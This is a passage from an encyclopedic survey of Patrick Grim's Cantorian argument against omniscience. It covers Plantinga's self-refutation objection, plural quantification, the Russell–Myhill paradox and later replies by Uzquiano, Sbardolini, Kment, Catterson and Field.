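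By Grim's account, Keith Simmons argued in a 1990 talk for something like the view that there can be things without any truths about them. Grim replies in *The Being That Knew Too Much* (2000) that such a view violates our basic concept of truth, and says that the objection became much less important in Simmons's published article, "On an Argument Against Omniscience" (1993). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the article only as a technical reply in terms of levels of sets.

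A critical blog post, *Grim's Cantorian Argument Against Omniscience* (2011), attributes a different argument to Simmons. On this account, Grim has to assume that there is at least one truth for every cardinal number, the kind of number that measures the size of a set. To state this assumption, he must speak of all cardinal numbers, and there are too many of them to form a set. Simmons constructs a version of the liar paradox from such talk and argues that Grim can escape it only by assuming a language with at least as many sentences as there are cardinal numbers, which would beg the question. The blog post objects that there may be truths no sentence expresses. If the account is right, Simmons's argument also does not affect the direct version of Grim's argument, because that version does not mention cardinal numbers.

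### A conclusion about all propositions

In his fourth letter Plantinga introduced a new objection, that Grim's position undermines itself. He developed it in the next letter into an argument that no Cantorian argument against universal propositions can be sound, meaning valid with true premises. In steps:

1. Let N be the proposition that no proposition is about all propositions.
2. N says something about every proposition, so N is itself a universal proposition.
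3. A valid argument for N needs at least one universal premise, such as the premise that for every one-to-one mapping from propositions onto propositions there is a diagonal proposition. Call this premise U.
4. If all the premises are true, so is N. Then there are no universal propositions. Since U could not exist without being universal, U does not exist.
5. A proposition that does not exist is not true, so the premises are not all true.
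6. Therefore no argument for N is sound.

Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work". But he thought it reinforced a point they had already agreed on, that asserting N is self-defeating. The first two steps are enough to show that N is not true, because N would be a counterexample to itself. The later steps matter because they extend the problem to the premises, so Grim cannot avoid it by leaving the conclusion unstated.

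Even so, the argument establishes that there are universal propositions only if the words "no proposition is about all propositions" express one. Grim could say that they express no proposition. Plantinga's answer was that this is also a universal claim, since it says of every proposition that the sentence does not express it. He added that we understand "Every proposition is true or not true" and can draw consequences from it, so it is hardly meaningless.

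Grim had suggested putting phrases like "all propositions" in scare quotes, to mention such talk without engaging in it. Plantinga asked what the conclusion would be without the quotes. If there was no answer, he did not understand the conclusion and could not accept it. Grim replied that some things can perhaps be said only with such devices. He then offered another wording, that the concept of a proposition about all propositions is incoherent, like the concept of a round square. Plantinga could understand this only as the claim that nothing could fall under the concept. But that means that, necessarily, every proposition fails to be about all propositions, which is itself a claim about all propositions.

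### Trouble for the opponent, one candidate at a time

Grim's preferred answer was to assert no conclusion. Plantinga states certain beliefs, and Grim merely helps him see that they lead to "confusion and consternation". Such an argument requires only that the opponent accept its premises.

Plantinga replied that he would then be in the very odd position of believing premises that together imply that one of them does not exist. A proposition that implies its own nonexistence cannot be true, so he would have good reason to stop believing one of the premises, but no reason to stop believing that every proposition is true or not true. This reply only partly succeeds. If Plantinga believed every premise, he would be inconsistent whether or not Grim could state a conclusion. He avoids this by rejecting the diagonal premise. The self-reference argument gives him a further reason to reject that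 premise instead of universal propositions, but he still has to reject it. Grim made a similar point when he said that Plantinga would have to fall back on denying the diagonal.

Grim also proposed to deal with one candidate at a time. When someone puts forward a particular set of all truths, omniscient being or universal proposition, Grim shows that this candidate leaves something out, without having to claim that every other candidate would fail too. Plantinga conceded that such an argument might have no universal premise, but part of its premises would still be about all propositions. To attack "For every proposition p, God knows p if and only if p is true", Grim would begin with the premise that if there is such a proposition, there is a one-to-one mapping from the propositions it is about onto all propositions. The second half of this premise is a universal proposition. If Grim's argument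 were sound, an equally good argument would show that this half does not exist, and then the premise would not exist either.

This last answer depends on a premise about a mapping onto all propositions, and not every version of the argument has such a premise. The direct version described earlier takes a particular set of truths and identifies a truth outside it, using premises only about that set's members and subsets. Plantinga's objection does not affect this version. But he has already agreed that no set contains all the truths God knows, so the direct version does not apply to God's knowledge as he understands it. To apply it there without a set, Grim would again need a diagonal truth about exactly some of the things God knows.

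By 2000 Grim had "the gravest second thoughts" about the self-reference problem. He now held that refuting an assumption does not always entitle one to assert its negation, because the negation may contain the same incoherent concept. Other claims also commit a speaker to too much when put in the obvious way. For example, Ponce de León sought the fountain of youth, but it does not follow that there is a fountain he sought. Grim thought that even if no general conclusion were available, the argument would still work as a "logic bomb" against each new claim of omniscience. The defender of omniscience already speaks of all propositions, so he has little ground to object when the premises do too. This answers the objection to the wording of the premises, but it does not answer a defender who refuses to accept the diagonal, a reply Grim himself considered better.

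Lembke was not persuaded by the logic bomb, and asked what is wrong with saying that God knows all truths if Grim does not deny that there is a totality of them. This objection is hasty, since one can show that a view is inconsistent without defending an alternative. Lembke's better objection is that the same method would work just as well against "All existing things exist", which gives anyone who accepts that sentence a reason to distrust the method.

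Lembke also applied the self-reference objection to Grim's 1984 conclusion that no set contains all truths. That statement is about all sets, and there is no set of all sets, so it cannot be true if "all" requires a set. Lembke concluded that Grim's argument is unsound, but the objection applies only if the argument is combined with the claim that "all" requires a set. Plantinga could accept the 1984 result because he rejected that claim, but Grim defended the claim and so could not state the result in the ordinary way.

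### Whether the problem is about omniscience

Plantinga insisted throughout that the difficulty, if there is one, affects "No proposition is both true and false" just as much as "God knows every truth", so it has nothing special to do with God. He also thought of omniscience as the greatest possible perfection in knowledge, and of knowing every truth as one way of describing that perfection. If the Cantorian argument ruled out that description, a theist would need a different one but would not have to give up omniscience.

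Grim agreed that the problem was general and said he had never claimed otherwise. He argued that it was still a problem for omniscience, repeating his earlier point that knowledge might have no maximum. Plantinga conceded that this was possible. Grim conceded that a theist could still think of God's knowledge as divine in kind or extent, though it might not literally count as omniscience. Lembke pointed out that atheists also need unrestricted talk, since to deny that there is an omniscient being is to say of everything there is that it is not omniscient.

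Lembke found Grim's later position confusing. In "Plenum Theory" (2008), Grim and Nicholas Rescher wrote that Cantor's theorem gives no sufficient ground for calling a totality of all truths impossible. Yet Grim, in *Problems with Omniscience*, calls the assumption that truth forms a final totality "provably false". The two statements are compatible if the second assumes ordinary logic. Grim and Rescher explored totalities that have a distinct member for each of their subcollections. Grim thought that allowing such totalities would probably mean giving up the law that every proposition is true or not true, the law that none is both, or both laws. Plantinga had defended omniscience by comparing it with the first law, so he would have gained little from a logic that saved omniscience by abandoning that law.

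## Speaking of all propositions without a set, 1994 to 2026

Grim and Plantinga never settled whether "all" can range over things that form no set. Richard Cartwright took up the question in general terms in "Speaking of Everything" (1994) and attacked what he called the All-in-One Principle. *Unrestricted Quantification*, a survey of the debate, describes this principle as the widespread view that a domain of quantification is itself an object, namely a set or something like one. Grim had relied on the principle against Plantinga. Cartwright thought that quantification does not require such an object. To speak of all the cookies in a jar, we need only the cookies, whether or not there is also a set of them.

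### Plurals and unrestricted quantification

Boolos (1984), in *To Be is to be a Value of a Variable*, had already shown how to speak of many things together without collecting them into a set. For example, "Some critics admire only one another" means that there are some critics, each of whom admires nobody except others among them. Standard logic cannot express this, because each of its variables stands for one thing at a time, so logicians used to translate the sentence as a claim about a set of critics. Boolos instead read it as a claim about the critics themselves. This approach is called plural quantification, and its basic phrases are "there are some things" and "is one of them".

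The difference matters most where no set exists. One can say without contradiction that there are some sets that are all and only the sets that are not members of themselves, whereas a set of them would lead to Russell's paradox. Similarly, one can apparently speak of all the truths together, although no set contains them all. Philosophers call some things taken together a plurality. The noun is singular, but on Boolos's view it does not stand for an additional object.

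In *Everything* (2003), Timothy Williamson defended quantification over absolutely everything. In ordinary speech, "everything" usually has an unstated restriction. A traveller who says she has packed everything means everything she needs for the journey. Williamson held that we can also use the word without restriction, and that people who deny this have the same kind of trouble stating their view as Grim had.

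The main argument against unrestricted quantification, which Logic Matters' *AbsGen Archives* sets out in discussing Kit Fine, starts from any use of "everything" that its user believes to be unrestricted. We then introduce a wider use, on which there is an object that has as members all the things the original use covers. By Separation, there is also an object whose members are just those of the original things that are not members of themselves. By Russell's reasoning, this object cannot be one of the original things, so the original "everything" left something out. Williamson denies that whatever interprets a word like "everything" is an object. On this view, we can generalise about interpretations only by quantifying into predicate position, so we cannot grammatically ask whether an interpretation is one of the things. As a result, Williamson cannot say in plain English that interpretations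 are not things, because that sentence treats them as things.

### The paradox without sets

Plural quantification lets Plantinga speak of all truths, but it also gives Grim the diagonal he needed for an argument without sets. Suppose that for any plurality of truths there is a truth about exactly those truths, such as the truth that they are all true, and that different pluralities have different truths about them. A truth is an outsider if it is about some truths and is not one of them.

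1. There are outsiders. The truth that it is true that snow is white is about one truth, that snow is white, and on a fine-grained view it is a different truth.
2. So there are some truths that are all and only the outsiders.
3. There is a truth r about exactly the outsiders.
4. Suppose r is not an outsider. Then r is not one of the truths it is about, which makes it an outsider.
5. Suppose r is an outsider. Then r is about some truths that do not include it. Different pluralities have different truths about them, so these truths can only be the outsiders, and r is not an outsider.

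This is the plural form of the Russell–Myhill paradox, which Russell stated for classes in 1903. In *Russell-Myhill and Grounding*, Kment credits the plural version to Vann McGee and Agustín Rayo (2000) and to Gabriel Uzquiano (2015). The argument does not refer to any set, mapping or size.

The argument depends on three assumptions besides ordinary logic. Step 2 assumes that there is a plurality for every condition that something meets. Steps 3 and 5 assume that every plurality has a proposition of its own. The argument also assumes that "truths" is unrestricted throughout. If it covered only some truths, r could fall outside them, and there would be no contradiction. At least one of these assumptions, or ordinary logic, must be rejected.

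Beall's coarse-grained propositions give up distinctness, and Uzquiano (2015), in *A Neglected Resolution of Russell's Paradox of Propositions*, also recommends giving it up. On Uzquiano's view, the paradox limits how finely propositions can differ, so some of them cannot discriminate between classes with different members. "Knows every truth" then keeps its ordinary meaning. Giving up distinctness need not lead to Beall's view that there is only one necessary truth. Fritz, in *How Fine-Grained Is Reality?*, points out that the argument does not even settle whether a proposition p is the same as the proposition that p and p. So a theist who gives up distinctness need not accept that a child who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 knows all of mathematics. But the loss is still considerable. Sbardolini (2021), in *Aboutness Paradox*, objects that it affects every account on which a proposition's identity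 depends on what it is about, including accounts that do not give propositions a sentence-like structure.

### Truths in stages

Someone who wants to keep fine-grained truths can deny that we ever speak of all of them. A concept is indefinitely extensible if any definite collection of its instances yields a further instance. Luna (2012) applied this idea to truth in *Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility*, and connected Grim's Cantorian argument with mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us. If truths do not form a definite collection, the argument shows only that any definite collection of them can be extended.

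Sbardolini worked out a version of this idea in detail. He distinguishes the propositions that sentences express from the propositions we can refer to and quantify over. We begin with a domain of individuals and sets of them. A sentence about these things, such as "Sal is running", expresses a proposition that need not be in the domain. We can then add it to the domain, and sentences about the larger domain express further propositions. At each stage, some of the truths available so far are outsiders. The truth about exactly those outsiders becomes available only at a later stage, so it is not one of them. That does not make it one of them, because they are only the outsiders of the earlier stage.

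The same device handles a puzzle from Arthur Prior. Suppose Epimenides believes that nothing he believes is the case. If that belief generalises over itself, we can prove by ordinary logic that Epimenides believes at least one falsehood and at least one truth. But if this is his only belief, it is hard to see what the truth could be. On Sbardolini's account the proof fails, because the belief does not generalise over itself.

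The drawback is that nobody can quantify over all propositions at once. Sbardolini's formal language has no unrestricted quantifier over propositions, yet he describes its models in a stronger language, where he can refer to all the stages. He calls this "perhaps philosophically disturbing". Whittle (2022), in *The Iterative Solution to Paradoxes for Propositions*, arranges sets, properties and propositions in a similar hierarchy and accepts that no proposition quantifies over absolutely all propositions. He considers this no worse than the limits of standard set theory. But set theorists who reject a set of all sets still state axioms about every set, and on Whittle's account no proposition is that general.

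On such a view, "God knows every truth", said at some stage, means that God knows every truth available at that stage. Sbardolini's language has an operator for what holds however far one extends the domain, so it can also express the stronger claim that, however far one extends the domain, God knows every truth then available. This claim is meaningful and the Cantorian argument does not refute it, but it does not describe a single completed body of knowledge. *Fragmented Truth* (Yu 2016) treats the concept of truth itself as indefinitely extensible, so that "true" has a series of ever more inclusive meanings. "Knows every truth" would have a corresponding series. Luna's alternative is to define omniscience without quantifying over a totality too large to be a set.

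### Truths that do not form a plurality

Kment keeps fine-grained propositions by questioning the plurality of outsiders. His reason is independent of the paradox and concerns grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds. He assumes that a plurality exists partly in virtue of the existence of each thing in it, that a proposition exists partly in virtue of the existence of whatever it is about, and that no fact holds even partly in virtue of itself, whether directly or through a chain of other facts.

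These principles imply that every truth about some truths is an outsider, meaning that it is not one of the truths it is about. If it were one of them, its existence would help to explain the plurality's existence, which would help to explain its own. But a truth about exactly the outsiders would itself be an outsider, and so would be one of the truths it is about, which is a contradiction. Hence either no plurality consists of exactly the outsiders, or no truth is about exactly them.

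Plantinga's refusal to accept every diagonal proposition suggests the second option, while Kment takes the first. He keeps a proposition for every sentence and places sets, pluralities and propositions in levels, each depending only on things at lower levels. There is no last level, and a plurality can include only propositions from below some level. The outsiders below a given level form a harmless plurality, but there is no plurality of all outsiders or of all propositions.

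All of Kment's levels actually exist, unlike Sbardolini's later stages, so "every proposition" can range over the whole hierarchy. "God knows every truth" remains meaningful in its unrestricted sense, even though there are no things that are all the truths. This combination is uncomfortable because Cartwright had made it plausible that we can speak of all the cookies without a set by pointing to the cookies, and Kment has no plurality of truths to point to. Kment also acknowledges that his principle about pluralities treats them as existing in addition to the things they include, which Boolos's reading was meant to avoid. If "every proposition is true or not true" were about, in Kment's sense, each proposition, it would be about itself and could not exist. He therefore needs a narrower notion of what a proposition is about than Plantinga's.

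Kment's solution also does not cover properties, and Fritz gives a version of the paradox that uses only them. In this version, a proposition is a stone-thrower if it attributes to the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 some property that it lacks itself. Let P be the proposition that attributes being a stone-thrower to the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4. If P were not a stone-thrower, it would lack the property it attributes, and so would be one. So P is a stone-thrower, which means it attributes to the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 some property F that P lacks. Since P has the property of being a stone-thrower, F must be a different property. P therefore attributes two different properties to the same thing, which fine-grained propositions should never do.

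Grounding does not help with properties, because a property does not exist in virtue of its instances. Humanity, for example, does not depend on Socrates. Kment leaves this case for future work and argues that his approach is no less unified than giving up fine-grained propositions. His approach treats the paradoxes about sets, pluralities and conjunctions of propositions in the same way as Russell's paradox about sets. The coarse-grained reply has no counterpart for Russell's paradox, where the corresponding move would be to deny that two things identical to a third are identical to each other. This defence is fair but limited. Grim had already restated his argument with properties, so a defender of omniscience has to address the unsolved case.

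### Indeterminate membership and non-classical logic

The contradiction in the plural argument comes from assuming that r either is or is not an outsider. In *Plenum Theory*, Rescher and Grim reject the corresponding assumption for collections. It may be undetermined whether something belongs to what they call a collectivity. A plenum is a collectivity with a distinct member for each of its sub-collectivities. Truths are one of their examples, provided that we distinguish truths by their formulation as well as their meaning.

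If each sub-collectivity of a plenum is paired with a different member of the plenum, Cantor's reasoning yields a diagonal sub-collectivity, and a contradiction follows whether or not its partner belongs to it. Rescher and Grim conclude that the partner neither belongs nor fails to belong, because the question of membership makes no more sense here than division by zero. In their view, "neither" is not a third possibility, so the paradox cannot be revived by adding the undetermined cases to the diagonal.

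If it is undetermined what belongs to a collectivity, it can also be undetermined whether all its members have some feature. Rescher and Grim make an exception for features that the members have as a matter of logic or concepts alone. In *Truth without truths*, Catterson (2023) applies this point to omniscience. The proposition that the diagonal's partner belongs to the diagonal is neither determinately true nor determinately untrue, so its membership in the plenum of truths is undetermined. "God knows every truth" is therefore not determinately true even if God exists, unless God's existence is a conceptual necessity. If God does not exist, the sentence is false, since any ordinary truth is a counterexample. The sentence is meaningful, but a theist could not truly assert it.

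Catterson also doubts that such a collectivity is a single thing. Suppose one collectivity has the members a and b, and another has a and b while c's membership is undetermined. If collectivities with the same members are identical, it is undetermined whether these are one collectivity or two. If their defining conditions distinguish them instead, the collectivity of humans could differ from that of featherless bipeds even if both had the same members. This second consequence is less strange than Catterson suggests, since two properties can also differ while having the same instances. The objection about omniscience is stronger.

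Field (2026), in *Propositions, Properties, and Paradox*, also restricts classical logic, but for properties and propositions rather than collections. Field wants to keep the principles that every predicate expresses a property and that a thing has the property of being F exactly if it is F. These are inconsistent in classical logic because of the property of not having oneself. Plantinga avoided the inconsistency by denying that there is such a property, which Field finds awkward. The predicate "is either a blue balloon or a property that does not have itself" is surely true of blue balloons, so it should express a property. But it is hard to see which property it expresses if none corresponds to its second half.

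Field shows that the two principles can be combined by adapting Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences can have the value 1, 0 or ½. The claim that the paradoxical property has itself gets ½, as do liar propositions, which are equivalent to the claim that they themselves are untrue. Field prefers a fairly coarse account of when properties are identical. But in 1984 Myhill had suggested a similar theory in which any two predicates express different properties, so a non-classical logic can also be combined with very fine distinctions between properties.

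Field does not discuss omniscience, but his values can be applied to it. "God knows every truth" can be read as saying that each proposition is either not true or known by God. A universal claim gets the lowest value of any of its instances. For a liar proposition, "it is not true" gets ½, and "God knows it" cannot get 1 if only truths can be known. So the whole claim gets at most ½, much as it does for plena. This result may be avoidable, because Field holds that claims about every member of a restricted class call for a special conditional, which the 2026 paper leaves aside. "Knows every truth" is thus meaningful in this logic, but whether it can be fully true depends on how one understands "every truth".

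### Truth without units

Catterson agrees that we can speak of all truths without there being a totality of them, but thinks that theists need the totality anyway. According to many theologies of creation, God compared complete ways the world could be and chose one for its overall goodness or harmony. That judgement is about a whole and cannot be reduced to judgements about single truths. A defender of plurals can answer that some things have a feature together that none of them has alone, as when people surround a building, so God could compare pluralities of possible truths without each plurality being an object. The Russell–Myhill paradox is the more serious difficulty for the defender, because it arises for pluralities too.

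Catterson's own solution is that truths cannot be counted the way dogs can. Frege observed that a concept yields a definite finite number only if it marks off the things that fall under it and does not let us divide them arbitrarily into parts. Half a cup of water is still water, so the concept "water" provides no unit for counting. Catterson argues that "proposition" is similar. A proposition represents reality, and since it is neither linguistic nor physical, all of its parts also represent. It is like a perfectly detailed picture of a llama, any portion of which is a picture of some portion of the llama. Every portion can be accurate or inaccurate, so every portion is a proposition, and the concept does not determine where one proposition ends and the next begins. There is therefore no definite number of truths to which Cantor's theorem could apply.

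On this account, an omniscient being knows one thing, a perfectly accurate and fully detailed representation of the actual world. If propositions are abstract objects independent of minds, no other truth exists separately from this one. If they are products of acts of representing, other truths exist only where someone has performed the act. It may be possible for each set of truths to have a truth about it, but it does not follow that such truths already exist. The account replaces "knows every truth" with "knows the whole truth", which is meaningful but is a new definition of omniscience.

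It is doubtful that something has no number of parts just because it can be divided arbitrarily. One can divide a line in any way one likes, and mathematicians still say how many parts it has. Frege's criterion, as Catterson notes, concerned only finite numbers. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that portions of the great representation do not exist as separate things.

Negative truths are a further problem, since it is unclear how a picture could show that there are no unicorns. Catterson replies that a language without a word for "not" can still express some propositions, and that representations can resemble logical structure as well as visible things. The first reply shows that pictures can be true or false, but an omniscient being must also know the truths that such a language cannot express. Catterson therefore needs the second reply to explain how a representation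 of everything that exists also represents that nothing else exists.
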